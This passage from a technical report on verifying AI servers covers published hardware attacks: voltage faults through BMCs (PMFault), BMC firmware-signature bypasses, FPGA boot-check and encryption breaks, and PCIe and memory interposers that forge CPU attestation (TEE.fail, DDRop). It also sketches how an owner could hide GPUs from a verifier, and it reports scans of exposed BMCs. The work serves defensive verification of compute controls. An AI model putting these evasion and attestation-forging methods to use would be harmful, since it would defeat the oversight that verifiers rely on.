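An SPDM session that ends at the BMC protects messages against other chips on the bus, but not against the BMC itself. If the session ran from the outside verifier to the device, the BMC could not change the messages inside it or invent a "busy" reply, and encryption would also stop the BMC from reading them. A device that checked the requester's identity could refuse firmware updates or configuration changes from unauthorized requesters. But simple parts such as voltage regulators and identity chips generally do not support SPDM.

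Even with an encrypted session between the verifier and the device, the BMC could still drop or delay messages, or relay them to a genuine device in another machine. Regular "heartbeat" messages would reveal a broken connection, but the owner could blame it on a power cut or a network fault.

Support is also incomplete. NVIDIA's GPUs already use SPDM sessions for confidential computing. For its network devices, however, its December 2025 list of supported commands contains no key exchange, and NVIDIA offers support only "upon request", according to *Secure Messages using SPDM* (2025). The standard is still changing. DMTF's *Secured Messages using SPDM over MCTP Binding Specification* (2025) reached version 2.0.0 in October 2025.

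### When the inventory and the signed reports disagree

Suppose a verifier inspects a server at installation and records the serial numbers and public keys of its eight GPUs. A year later, it downloads the inventory and requests a signed report from each GPU, with the following results.

| Source | GPUs 1 to 7 | GPU 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned inventory | Recorded serial numbers, current firmware | Recorded serial number, current firmware |
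| Signed reports | Recorded keys, digests of current firmware | A different key that NVIDIA certified, digests of older firmware |

The verifier can conclude that a genuine GPU answered the eighth request, that it is not the GPU recorded at installation, and that it was running the older firmware when it last measured itself. The inventory entry for GPU 8 does not describe this GPU. The verifier should believe the signed report over the inventory on identity and firmware, because forging the report would require a private key, whereas the owner had several opportunities to edit the inventory.

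This does not prove that the owner cheated, because a technician may have replaced a broken GPU and the BMC may have kept the old entry. NVIDIA's GB300 software had a similar bug, in which replaced GPUs stayed on a list. After such a repair, the owner should be able to produce the repair record and the broken GPU. But the original GPU could also be working somewhere else, and the new one could be responding from another machine.

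The verifier could send fresh random numbers for all nine known keys at once, with a short deadline. If nine valid reports come back, the owner has access to at least nine working GPUs, although the inventory lists eight. If only eight come back, the ninth GPU may be broken or switched off, or the owner may be withholding its report. Signed reports can establish a minimum number of GPUs but not a maximum, because the owner does not have to provide a report from a GPU that the verifier doesn't know about.

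If the inventory and the signed reports had agreed, the verifier would have learned very little from the inventory, because a dishonest owner can read the signed reports and edit the inventory to match them.

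## Laboratory attacks on management controllers, network adapters and programmable logic

A voltage regulator acts on any well-formed command that reaches it over its management bus. On some servers, an attacker who can send such commands can attack the CPU, even if the CPU can produce signed evidence about itself.

### PMFault: changing the CPU's voltage through the BMC

The main target of Chen and Oswald's PMFault attack was a Supermicro X11SSL-CF motherboard with an Intel Xeon E3-1220 v6 processor. The attack runs entirely in software and requires administrator (root) access to the operating system on the CPU, but no physical access or BMC password. Chen and Oswald soldered wires to their own board only to study it.

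Chen and Oswald lowered the processor's voltage to attack SGX, an Intel feature that creates enclaves, protected regions of the processor that even root should not be able to read or alter. A processor running at slightly too low a voltage can make arithmetic mistakes before it crashes. If the enclave is signing with RSA, a standard signature method, one faulty signature can reveal the private key. Of 253 tests run in about nine hours, 194 produced faults and 66 revealed the key, a success rate of 26%.

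They also raised the regulator's output to 2.84 V on a CPU with a specified maximum of 1.52 V, which destroyed the CPU within seconds. They repeated this with a second, identical CPU, then stopped "for environmental and financial reasons".

An earlier attack, Plundervolt, lowered the voltage through a setting in the CPU. Intel responded with an update that disabled the setting and let a remote party confirm through SGX attestation that it was off. PMFault does not use that setting, so the update has no effect on it. SGX attestation does not cover the BMC's firmware, the other devices on the bus, or the jumpers that connect the regulator to the bus. A remote party could therefore receive a valid report from an enclave while an attacker was extracting the enclave's keys.

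Signed measurements of the BMC would have helped only partly. Chen and Oswald could reach the regulator by installing modified BMC firmware, which a digest of the whole firmware would reveal. But they could also send the commands through an ordinary management function of the unmodified BMC, and the measurements would then correctly show approved firmware. The measurements would help in that case only if it were known that this version lets the host change the CPU's voltage, and the verifier stopped accepting it.

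### Fixes for PMFault

Chen and Oswald crashed two more Supermicro X11 boards by lowering the voltage. On an ASRock board they could not set the voltage precisely, but they could switch off the CPU's power. An administrator then had to visit the machine to restore it. Supermicro lent them a newer board, the X12DPi-NT6, which resisted the attack. That board checks the signature on BMC firmware updates, its BMC filters commands to the regulator, and its regulator has no connection to the CPU's management bus.

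Supermicro's *Voltage Regulator Module (VRM) and Inter-Integrated Circuit (I²C) Overvolting/Undervolting, January 2023* (2023) nevertheless lists the X12 product line as affected, along with the X11, H11 and H12. Chen and Oswald tested only one X12 board, so other boards in the line may lack the tested board's protections. Supermicro's remedy was new, signed BMC firmware for every affected model. Once a customer installs it, the board cannot go back to unsigned firmware.

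Chen and Oswald doubt that signatures are enough, because a future flaw could open another route to the bus. They recommend a regulator with a hardwired voltage limit, which would prevent attackers from destroying CPUs. For SGX, they want protection inside the CPU package, such as continuous monitoring of the supply voltage. Intel told them that its own server motherboards were not vulnerable, but did not comment on the effect on SGX.

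### Bypassing the BMC's firmware check

The signature check on BMC firmware has itself failed repeatedly. NVIDIA's offensive security team found a flaw in Supermicro's check, which Supermicro patched in January 2025. Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, describes how the security company Binarly bypassed that patch and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro boards. Supermicro patched both, and Binarly bypassed the new patches too. The final fixes came out in January 2026, according to Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*

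The attacker needs administrator access to the BMC. The uploaded firmware file supplied its own list of the regions that the signature covered, so a malicious file could pass the check and still install unapproved code, which then ran every time the BMC started. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* warns that this code would also give access to the server's main operating system.

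Supermicro rates the severity of the two flaws disclosed in September 2025 at 7.2 out of 10 and knows of no malicious use. The score would be 9.8 if the attacker needed no special privileges. The higher score is more accurate for a governed system, because the owner already has those privileges.

Binarly experimented on two boards, the X12STW-F and the X13SEM-F, but Supermicro lists about 90 motherboards affected by one of the flaws. Some of them, such as the H13DSG-OM and H14DSG-OM, appear from their model names to be for GPU servers. The H14DSG-OM is also on Supermicro's January 2026 list, so owners of that board needed at least two rounds of fixes.

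At start-up, the X13SEM-F's hardware root of trust checked only the BMC's bootloader, the small program that starts the kernel (the core of the operating system). Binarly's modified kernel therefore still ran. An owner or verifier who read "root of trust" on the product page could easily have assumed that it covered everything.

Mosayyebzadeh, Ravago and colleagues (2019), in *A Secure Cloud with Minimal Provider Trust*, distinguish attestation from validation, which only checks that a trusted party signed the firmware. They prefer attestation because signed firmware can still have bugs. It also gives a verifier a second chance when validation fails, but only for the regions that the digest covers:

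- A signed digest of the bootloader alone would have exposed the X12STW-F attack, in which Binarly replaced the bootloader, but missed the modified kernel on the X13SEM-F.
- A signed digest of all the BMC's code, taken by a separate chip, would have exposed both.
- If the measuring software had used the file's own list of regions, it could have computed the approved digest for a modified BMC, just as the signature check did.

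A verifier should therefore ask which regions a BMC's digest covers and which chip selects them. Attestation adds little time. In a prototype by Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues, attesting a server's start-up firmware and software lengthened the server's preparation from just under four minutes to just over five.

Ivanov concludes that the January 2026 patches fix the flaws and block downgrades to the vulnerable versions. Two weaknesses remain. Supermicro did not replace its signing keys, and on the X13SEM-F the new checks run in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where someone with root access might bypass them. A BMC password does not necessarily give root access, since Supermicro's X11SSL-CF offers administrators only a restricted command line. But other flaws might provide it. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), for example, announced privilege escalation flaws in OpenBMC, which could give a user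 more control than the BMC's maker intended.

These bypasses also weaken the defences against PMFault. On the X12DPi-NT6, the regulator still connects to the BMC, which also contains the filter that blocks dangerous commands. An owner who could install modified firmware on a board with this design could probably remove the filter and control the CPU's voltage again. This is an inference, as Binarly's experiments did not involve voltage.

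### Thrangrycat: defeating a boot check in an FPGA

Programmable logic can have as much influence over a machine as a BMC. In Cisco's ASR 1001-X router, an FPGA checks the firmware that starts the main processor, and resets the processor after about 100 seconds if the check fails. Cisco calls this its Trust Anchor module. In *Defeating Cisco Trust Anchor*, Kataria, Housley and colleagues showed that an attacker could rewrite the FPGA's configuration, the file that defines its circuits, so that it never reset the processor. The flaw became public in May 2019 under the name Thrangrycat.

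The attack needed root access to the router's operating system. Kataria and colleagues also found a flaw that gave this access to a remote attacker who could already log in to the router. The FPGA could not authenticate its configuration, and Cisco's update software accepted any file that the FPGA could load.

The change took only 15 bytes, plus corrected checksums. An FPGA can have hundreds of thousands of logic cells, and working out what they all do is extremely difficult. Kataria and colleagues avoided this by studying only the few hundred pins that connect the chip to the rest of the board. They found which pin settings controlled the reset and changed those. The change also blocked further configuration updates, so the owner could not undo it with a normal software update.

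A Thrangrycat exploit for one hardware platform is unlikely to work on another, according to CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. CERT-EU's *Thrangrycat* (2019) warns that an attack could leave the device unusable until its hardware is replaced. Cisco disputed that the flaw affects the Trust Anchor, according to Tenable's *Thrangrycat*. Cisco worked on patches with the researchers, who argue that a proper fix requires different hardware, because a chip that software can reprogram is a poor choice for a root of trust.

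The router did not attest the FPGA's configuration while in service. If a separate root of trust had measured the flash chip that stores the configuration, the 15 changed bytes would have produced a different digest. If the FPGA had instead measured itself, an attacker could in principle have modified it to report the old digest. The FPGA on the DGX H100's GPU baseboard has an eRoT, so a verifier could probably detect a similar change there, but not in the CPLDs, which have none. Kataria and colleagues write that their methods could also be used to attack CPLDs, although they tested them on an FPGA.

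### Starbleed: breaking configuration encryption

Some FPGAs accept encrypted configurations, which should stop an attacker from reading or changing them. In April 2020, Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2020) announced that researchers had found a critical flaw in this protection and named it Starbleed. *The Unpatchable Silicon* (Ender, Moradi and Paar, 2021) describes Starbleed as a full break of the encryption in 7-series FPGAs from Xilinx, which AMD has since bought.

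The attacker needs access to an interface through which the FPGA loads its configuration. On some systems this may be possible remotely, though the attack requires detailed knowledge. The attacker can then copy the design or add malicious circuits to it. According to CASA, the three researchers' centre in Bochum, the flaw is in the silicon, so only a new chip removes it. All About Circuits quotes Moradi as saying that Xilinx's latest series was very unlikely to have the same flaw.

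Encryption is one of the obvious remedies for an attack like Thrangrycat, but Starbleed permanently breaks it on some chips. NVIDIA's firmware inventories do not give the model of the FPGA on its GPU baseboards, so a verifier can't tell from them whether that FPGA is affected, but could ask NVIDIA.

Signed measurements of the stored configuration would reveal a malicious replacement, even one the attacker had encrypted correctly. They would not reveal that someone had only decrypted and studied the design, which could help them prepare a later attack. They could also miss a configuration loaded straight into the running FPGA, because the copy in the flash chip would stay the same.

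### Network adapters as a route to the management bus

A network adapter's PCIe slot can also connect it to a management bus. Chen and Oswald point out that an attacker who took over a PCIe card's firmware could then send the same voltage commands as a compromised BMC, though they did not demonstrate this. A jumper on their X11SSL-CF motherboard keeps the slots disconnected from the bus by default, but they worry that a user might connect them without knowing the risk.

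In an AI server, an adapter's position in the data path probably matters more than its access to voltage regulators. For example, if the host reaches a GPU through one of the ConnectX adapters on the DGX B300's GPU baseboard, modified adapter firmware might be able to hide the GPU from the host's list of PCIe devices or misreport the traffic to other servers. Both possibilities are inferences from the layout.

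A verifier has better evidence about these adapters than about CPLDs, because the adapters can sign measurements. A signed report would probably expose replacement firmware. It could miss an attack on approved firmware that was already running, because it probably describes the firmware as it was at the last reset. It also wouldn't reveal commands the adapter had sent to other parts over a management bus.

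### The same kinds of control on a GPU baseboard

Chen and Oswald, Binarly, and Kataria et al. attacked server motherboards and a router, not GPU baseboards. The table below lists inferences about what an attacker with similar control might achieve in an AI server.

| Action | Part that an owner might modify or misuse | Closest experiment | What signed reports would probably reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
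| Hold a GPU in reset | FPGA or CPLD that drives the reset line | Thrangrycat, which stopped a reset | No report from that GPU, but not the cause if a CPLD is responsible |
| Hide a GPU from the inventory | HMC, BMC or programmable logic | BMC firmware bypasses | Altered HMC or BMC firmware, if the digest covers it |
| Change voltages or power limits | HMC, BMC or a voltage regulator | PMFault | Altered controller firmware, but not the misuse of a genuine command |
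| Falsify a status line, such as "GPU present" | FPGA or CPLD | Thrangrycat, which changed how pins behave | Altered FPGA firmware, but not an altered CPLD |

Hiding GPUs would be the most useful of these to an owner who had agreed to limit how many they have. Suppose a server has eight GPUs but its owner has declared four. Before a remote check, a modified CPLD holds the other four in reset and marks them as absent. The verifier receives four valid reports, and the unsigned inventory also lists four GPUs. The BMC and HMC can run approved firmware and still report the wrong number, because the CPLD falsifies the signals they read. After the check, the owner releases the four GPUs and restarts the server.

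This would work only if the CPLD controlled the right lines, and NVIDIA's inventories don't show which chip drives each GPU's reset. If the baseboard's FPGA does, the eRoT makes undetected tampering much harder. In either case, the manufacturer's sales records would help a verifier detect the deception. A verifier who knew that the baseboard had left the factory with eight GPUs, and knew their keys, could request a report from each one and ask why four did not answer.

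Changing a power limit would be easier to detect from outside the server. Suppose a rule limits each GPU to 500 W and the owner raises the limit to 700 W on all eight, while the management controller keeps reporting 500 W. The server could then draw an extra 1,600 W. A sealed meter on the server's mains supply would still measure the true draw, but the verifier would need to know how much power the rest of the machine normally uses.

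An attack on a GPU's own root of trust would be much more damaging. PMFault recovered a key from a CPU enclave, and Chen and Oswald cite work in which Buhren and colleagues, with physical access, used voltage faults to extract secret keys from the security processor in AMD CPUs. The owner of an AI server also has physical access, and could sign false reports if a similar attack extracted a GPU's attestation key. Neither a fresh random number nor a list of approved firmware would expose those reports. These experiments do not show that any current GPU is vulnerable, and its maker may have built in voltage monitors. A verifier should ask for the results of fault-injection tests on the root of trust, done with full control of the board's voltage regulators.

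## Laboratory attacks with devices inserted into a link

An owner who cannot change a chip's firmware may still be able to insert a device, called an interposer, into a link between that chip and another. The server does not measure the interposer, so the chips at both ends can return normal signed reports while it is in place. Researchers have demonstrated this on PCIe, memory and flash links, and the parts for the newest server-memory interposer cost $159.

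### Hermes: copying neural networks from PCIe traffic

*Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) considered an AI company that sells customers a machine containing a private model they are not supposed to copy. The researchers placed a commercial PCIe analyser, the Teledyne LeCroy Summit T3-16, between the host and the GPU and recorded the traffic while the model processed one image.

This produced millions of packets, of which only 1% to 2% were useful. To interpret them, the researchers had first run models they already knew and built a database matching the small programs a GPU runs to types of neural-network layer. The preparation took a great deal of reverse engineering. They then completely rebuilt three image-recognition networks, each in 5 to 17 minutes. On 10,000 test images, the copies were exactly as accurate as the originals. The tests used three consumer NVIDIA cards,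 the newest of them an RTX 2080 Ti.

Hermes depended on unencrypted traffic. With an H100 in confidential-computing mode, the same analyser would record mostly ciphertext. Gu and colleagues say this makes such snooping "more challenging", a fair description given the gaps they found in the encryption. The mode is optional, and if a GPU's owner leaves it off, the traffic is still unencrypted, as Hermes requires.

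The owner of a governed system often already has the model's weights and so would not need Hermes. The method might be more useful to the verifier. If the owner agreed to leave the link unencrypted, the verifier could use an analyser to learn what a GPU was running.

### Battering RAM and WireTap

Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt the memory of protected programs or virtual machines. On current servers the CPU computes, in outline,

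ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. *TEE Anchor* identifies this as a major root cause of the memory attacks disclosed in 2025. An observer without the key can still recognise repeated values and, for data with few possible values, build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to their contents.

Two teams published attacks within days of each other in autumn 2025, according to Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure*. Both put an interposer between a memory module and its slot. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives a cost range of $50 to $1,000 for the two attacks.

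Battering RAM, an active attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer that costs less than €50. The interposer makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, which gives the attacker access to protected data. The team's 2024 attack, BadRAM, did something similar by making a memory module misreport its size. Intel and AMD fixed that in software, but Battering RAM defeats the fixes. According to KU Leuven, it works on both Intel and AMD servers, needs only limited physical access to the motherboard and leaves no trace.

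WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, attacks SGX by passively observing ciphertexts and building a dictionary of them. *TEE.fail* (2025) says that both attacks, when used against SGX, were specific to third-generation Xeon platforms with DDR4 memory. That would have excluded the DGX H100, which uses fourth-generation Xeons and the newer DDR5.

### TEE.fail and Intel's attestation key

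The exclusion lasted about a month, until the WireTap researchers disclosed TEE.fail in October 2025. TEE.fail extends the attack to DDR5. Intel lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the memory interposition setup in *TEE.fail* for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They used outdated logic analysers and other second-hand supplies, and assembled the interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons.

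The attack also requires control of the operating system. TDX and SGX can be enabled on Intel's processors only with at least eight memory modules, which have 16 channels, and the equipment could observe only one channel. Chuang and colleagues therefore modified the system's kernel to place the target data on that channel. The server's owner could install such a kernel directly, while a thief would first have to break into the server.

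The researchers extracted the Provisioning Certification Key from a machine that Intel's attestation system rated fully up to date. This key certifies the keys that sign SGX and TDX reports, so they could use it to sign a report describing any software, including software running with no protection.

They also extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running in a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 EPYC processors. These processors can hide ciphertext from a malicious hypervisor, but they do not hide the signals on the memory bus.

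### What TEE.fail did to NVIDIA's GPU attestation

Chuang and colleagues passed off a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. They do not report extracting an NVIDIA key or forging an NVIDIA signature.

This worked because a protected GPU workload needs two signed reports, one from the CPU about the virtual machine and one from the GPU about itself. The remote user relies on approved software in the virtual machine to use the GPU that supplied the report. Once the researchers could forge the CPU's report, they could claim that the approved software was running when it was not.

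They demonstrated the attack on two applications, a notebook tool for programmers and a chat interface for a language model. Both used dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software under TDX. The applications passed NVIDIA's attestation even though the workloads ran without any of the promised protection.

A verifier of a governed system faces the same problem as when a dishonest BMC relays a request. The GPU's report is genuine, but the GPU might be in another machine. One of the better ways to check a server's links is to have approved software in a protected virtual machine confirm that encryption is on. TEE.fail undermines this check too, because the owner could forge the report that this software is running.

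### DDRop: a false report from a genuine CPU

TEE.fail's equipment was bulky, and the researchers had to slow the memory bus to use it. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) present a compact DDR5 interposer that runs at the memory's normal speed and takes minutes to install. The designs are public, and the parts for one system cost $159 when built in a batch of ten, excluding assembly and research.

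DDRop drops selected writes to memory, so the CPU later reads old data as if it were current. Because the old data still decrypts correctly, the encryption hardware detects nothing. Once the interposer is in place, an attacker who controls the hypervisor and the BIOS does the rest in software.

On Intel TDX, the attack can give a virtual machine control over the encrypted tables that decide which memory it can reach. De Meulemeester and colleagues used this in two ways:

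- They switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read its memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, and the victim's attestation status did not change. Intel's stronger memory-integrity mode prevents this attack.
- They started a virtual machine of their own and replaced its recorded launch measurement with that of a legitimate one. The CPU then signed the false measurement. The stronger integrity mode does not prevent this.

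Forging a launch measurement is the more useful attack for an owner under verification, because the owner could run unapproved software and present it as approved. Unlike TEE.fail, this attack does not steal a key. The expected CPU signs the report with the expected key, so recording every CPU's key at installation would not reveal the forgery.

DDRop also interferes with protected virtual machines on AMD's SEV-SNP, but the researchers report forged attestation only for Intel TDX. *Mior* (2026) describes a different attack that forges AMD's reports without an interposer. A malicious hypervisor can redirect the memory traffic of AMD's security processor to a device that the attacker controls, which leaves critical protections uninitialised. Because this attack is carried out entirely in software, a sealed enclosure would not prevent it.

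### Interposers on flash memory

Many chips in a server keep their firmware in a separate flash chip and load it at start-up. In the GB200 switch tray, for example, the eRoT measures two flash memories for each NVSwitch. If the root of trust and the protected chip read the flash separately, an interposer on the wires to the flash might supply approved firmware to the root of trust and altered firmware to the protected chip.

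A chip that checks the signature on everything it loads would reject the altered firmware, but it might still accept an old signed version. The same problem affects saved data, such as a count of failed password attempts. An attacker who cannot read or edit the data can still copy it and restore the old copy later.

Some flash chips try to prevent this with counters that can only go up. The processor increases the counter when it saves new data, and the next time it starts, it checks that the data and the counter agree. The flash chip authenticates the counter's value with a key it shares with the processor.

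Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026), in *Hello Again*, published the first practical security analysis of these counters in PCs that are on sale. With a low-cost interposer they found two serious flaws:

- Flash chips from Winbond, which has over 25% of the market for this type of flash, leak the shared key when an attacker briefly disturbs their supply voltage. The attacker can then forge counter values.
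- AMD's controller does not check that the counter has increased, so an interposer can block the increase unnoticed.

Either flaw let the researchers restore old data for a firmware TPM, which runs inside the processor and saves its state in flash. By repeatedly resetting the count of failed attempts, they could try every four-digit Windows PIN on an AMD laptop in 40 hours instead of 69 days. Trying every six-digit disk-encryption PIN on an Intel laptop would take 20 days instead of 19 years. The attack needed no interposer on two AMD desktops whose flash had no counters, because rewriting the flash with an old copy was enough.

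Werling and colleagues tested laptops and desktops and found no product that uses these counters to block old firmware. NVIDIA's eRoTs use fuses instead, and an interposer on the flash wires cannot restore a blown fuse. A verifier should ask where each part keeps its version limits and other security records, because an attacker may be able to roll back those in external flash. For example, Gu and colleagues note that an H100's confidential-computing setting can be stored in a separate memory chip and takes effect at the next reset.

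None of the affected companies has committed to fixing the underlying flaws. Microsoft responded by raising its recommended minimum PIN length to six digits, which does not protect other data in flash.

### How difficult each link is to intercept

The links in an AI server differ in speed by a factor of more than 100,000. The table lists their approximate data rates alongside the interposers and analysers described so far.

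| Link | Data rate per wire or lane | Experiment | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2C and SMBus | 0.1 to 1 Mbit/s | Interposer between a small computer and a pulse sensor | Cheap microcontroller |
| Firmware flash | Up to about 100 Mbit/s | Blocked counter updates, restored old data | Low-cost custom board |
| DDR4 memory | Up to 3.2 Gbit/s | Battering RAM, WireTap | Under €50 to about $1,000 |
| DDR5 memory | 4.8 to 6.4 Gbit/s | TEE.fail (reading), DDRop (dropping writes) | Under $1,000, and $159 |
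| PCIe 3.0 | 8 Gbit/s | Hermes (reading) | Commercial analyser |
| PCIe 5.0 | 32 Gbit/s | None of these | Commercial analysers exist |
| PCIe 6.0 | 64 Gbit/s | None of these | Commercial analysers exist |
| NVLink, Hopper and Blackwell | 100 and 200 Gbit/s | None of these | Proprietary link |

Changing a fast signal is harder than reading it. *REFault*, by Gloor, Jattke and Razavi, describes an earlier DDR5 interposer, built for research on memory errors from parts that cost about $144. It could not alter individual commands, because they can be only a few nanoseconds apart. Instead it held one wire at a fixed level for about 10 milliseconds, which affected many commands. Even in the most reliable setup, only 33% to 41% of attempts succeeded without crashing the machine. All three researchers later worked on DDRop, which drops writes reliably by exploiting the way server memory handles errors.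 Estimates of how difficult an attack is can therefore go out of date quickly.

PCIe 5.0 is considerably harder electrically, because each bit lasts only about 31 picoseconds. PCIe 6.0 sends two bits at a time by using four voltage levels, which leaves less room for error. But an owner might not have to solve these problems from scratch, because some large FPGAs have built-in PCIe 5.0 ports, and PCIe devices can fall back to older, slower speeds that cheaper equipment can handle. Where IDE is on, it would still protect the contents of the data on the link.

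NVLink is even faster, which makes inserting a device harder. Its protocol is also proprietary, and on an eight-GPU baseboard its wiring runs inside the circuit board. The copper cables between trays in the NVLink racks should be easier to reach.

None of these experiments used a hostile retimer or inserted a device into an NVLink connection, so whether either is feasible remains an open question. Other PCIe research puts the hostile device at the end of the link. *Thunderhammer* (2025), for example, describes using PCIe and Thunderbolt connections to flip bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby memory cells.

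The memory attacks would also be harder to carry out on some parts of an AI server. A GPU's main memory is in the same package as the GPU, and Gu and colleagues warn that opening the package is likely to destroy the chip. The Grace CPUs in GB200 racks, which none of these experiments tested, have soldered memory instead of modules in slots.

Cost is a weak barrier for the owner of an AI server. An eight-GPU machine costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so someone who owned many of them could afford memory interposition even at the old estimate of $170,000.

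### The vendors' reply

Intel and AMD both say that these physical attacks are outside their threat models. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan to provide mitigations for TEE.fail. Intel said TEE.fail did not change its earlier position on WireTap and Battering RAM.

According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of current CPUs through microcode, so a software update could not fix the underlying problem. An older version of SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because it varied the encryption on every write. But it supported only 512 MB of protected memory, compared with up to 1 TB on servers, and Intel discontinued it partly for performance reasons. As of 2026, *TEE Anchor* describes it as unrealistic to wait for robust hardware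 fixes.

The vendors' position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, because the cloud company guards its buildings and would lose business if its staff tampered with customers' machines. Intel tells users to consider how well a platform is physically protected, and says platform owners can help by identifying which platform certificates they hold.

In a governed system, that identification would confirm only that the CPU is held by the party under suspicion. *TEE Anchor* proposes a similar endorsement by the organisation that operates the machine, which has the same weakness. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from CPUs known to be in secure locations. This could work if someone other than the owner controlled access to the location.

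NVIDIA's threat model is broader. As Gu and colleagues describe it, the attacker may have physical access to the host and monitor or alter traffic between the CPU and the GPU, but may not open the chip's package, so a Hermes-style analyser is within scope. But NVIDIA's scheme depends on a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD CPU, so the weaknesses of that CPU's memory encryption also affect it.

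Surprise inspections would help more against DDRop than against TEE.fail. DDRop needs its interposer in place while the attacker sets up the false report, so an inspection might find it. An owner who used TEE.fail could extract the key once, remove the equipment and keep forging reports for as long as the verifier accepted that key. A signed CPU report is therefore little better evidence than the owner's word unless the verifier knows that nobody has tampered with the CPU since it left the factory.

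## Field observation: exposed management controllers and published flaws

In 2026 two security companies, Lava and runZero, searched for BMCs in everyday use. Both found tens of thousands that strangers could reach over the internet.

Both tested for a weakness in the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), an older remote-management protocol that many BMCs still offer alongside Redfish. Before the client proves it has the password, the BMC sends it a hash, a value computed from the password. An attacker can save the hash and test guesses against it on another computer, so the BMC records no failed logins. The weakness is part of the protocol's design and has been public since 2013 as CVE-2013-4786.

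### Lava's scan

On 6 May 2026, Lava found 36,872 internet addresses that answered IPMI requests, and 24,650 (67%) returned a password hash. According to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026), Lava judged that about a third of the passwords could be recovered from their hashes using public word lists or predictable factory formats. At 2,340 addresses, the password for a named account such as "ADMIN" was on a public list. Plumb (2026) reports in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* that IPMI and Redfish often share credentials, so a password guessed through one may also work on the other.

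Supermicro made most of the BMCs that responded. Each of its newer servers has its own factory password of ten capital letters, which allows about 141 trillion (26¹⁰) combinations. Eight GPUs could try them all in an estimated one hour. Lava recovered passwords in this format for two servers at a US company that rents out GPU machines. It didn't log in, and the company closed the exposure on the day it received the report or soon after. Supermicro said it would consider longer passwords for future hardware.

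BTW Media warns against reading too much into these numbers. Lava counted addresses, and one address can lead to several servers. A hash must still be cracked to reveal the password, and a recovered password does not show that anyone broke in. Supermicro's large share may also just reflect how many servers it sells.

### runZero's scans

In August 2026 HD Moore, runZero's founder, presented a larger study at the Black Hat security conference. TechSpot reported more than 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet and 126,761 inside corporate networks, with a critical flaw in 54% of the exposed BMCs and 29% of the internal ones. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* rounded the internal total to more than 120,000.

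runZero's web page on the research lists eight affected product families but gives no counts. Moore's Black Hat slides do, although they contain two slightly different sets of internet figures.

| Measure | Lava, internet | runZero, internet | runZero, corporate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMCs identified | 36,872 addresses | 82,455 or 83,659 | 130,430 |
| Answered IPMI | 36,872 | 40,634 or 50,945 | 72,996 |
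| Returned a password hash | 24,650 | 23,288 or 24,129 | 61,817 |
| Hosts at critical risk | Not reported | 28,532 | 37,493 |

The slides support the press figure for exposed BMCs and the 29% for corporate networks, but not the 54%. Even if every critical-risk host on the internet were a BMC, those hosts would make up only about 35% of exposed BMCs. TechSpot also reported that up to 75,000 exposed BMCs had the 2013 weakness, about three times the number in the slides. Moore had emailed journalists before the talk, so the press may have used an earlier count. runZero's *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp*, a notice for a second talk that week, gives a different figure again, with hashes from 75% of 140,000 targets.

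The number of exposed BMCs that return a hash is better supported, because Lava and runZero arrived at almost the same total. The two counts are not fully independent, though, since both companies found their targets with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.

Moore also classified 27,796 of the 126,151 internet hosts that answered, or 22%, as decoys that imitate real equipment to attract attackers, and left them out of the BMC count. If Lava did not filter out decoys, its totals are somewhat too high.

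### Machines missing from the counts

An internet scan misses BMCs on private networks, where NVIDIA tells customers to put them. Moore found 694 HPE controllers still using their factory passwords, and only six were on the public internet. His corporate sample, drawn from anonymised company inventories, fills part of this gap, but nothing in the slides indicates that it represents AI data centres.

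Moore warns of "strong survivor bias" in the internet data too. Presumably attackers have already compromised the most vulnerable machines or owners have taken them offline, so those that remain look safer than BMCs in general. By his count, an attacker could exploit 23% of devices on the internet without a password, compared with 29% of those in corporate networks. Before his new findings, the figures were 2% and 8%. His slides for the second talk put the earlier figures at 8% and 12%, with default and weak passwords included, so the size of the increase depends on what counts as easy to exploit.

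Neither company counted AI servers. Moore tried to identify the server behind each controller and succeeded for 2,758 of 87,735, about 3%. In *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, Markovic (2026) reported hundreds of exposed GPU servers, but the flaw was in DCGM Exporter, a program that publishes GPU statistics, not in a BMC.

The owner of a governed system doesn't need to guess the BMC's password, so even a complete count of exposed BMCs would not measure the risk that the owner alters records. Internet exposure matters mostly because an owner caught with altered records could blame an intruder, which the verifier would find hard to disprove. One of the HPE login pages that Lava found displayed a ransom note, so somebody other than the owner had probably edited what that controller showed. A verifier could reasonably require owners to keep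 BMCs on an isolated network, if only to remove this defence.

### From administrator to firmware

Moore's team confirmed 123 findings, including nine critical and 14 high-severity ones, and drafted 35 advisories. Most of the flaws require a valid login, which an owner already has. The flaws most useful to an owner let an administrator control firmware that the manufacturer meant to protect.

Moore divides a full attack into five steps: getting a session without a password, becoming an administrator, gaining root access to the BMC's operating system, changing its firmware, and taking over the host. A server's owner can skip the first two steps. According to Moore, combinations of flaws lead to administrator or root access, but changing the firmware "is tough" and taking over the host is harder still. Results differ by product, and the 15 cases he reports of proven code execution on physical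 machines involve only two makers.

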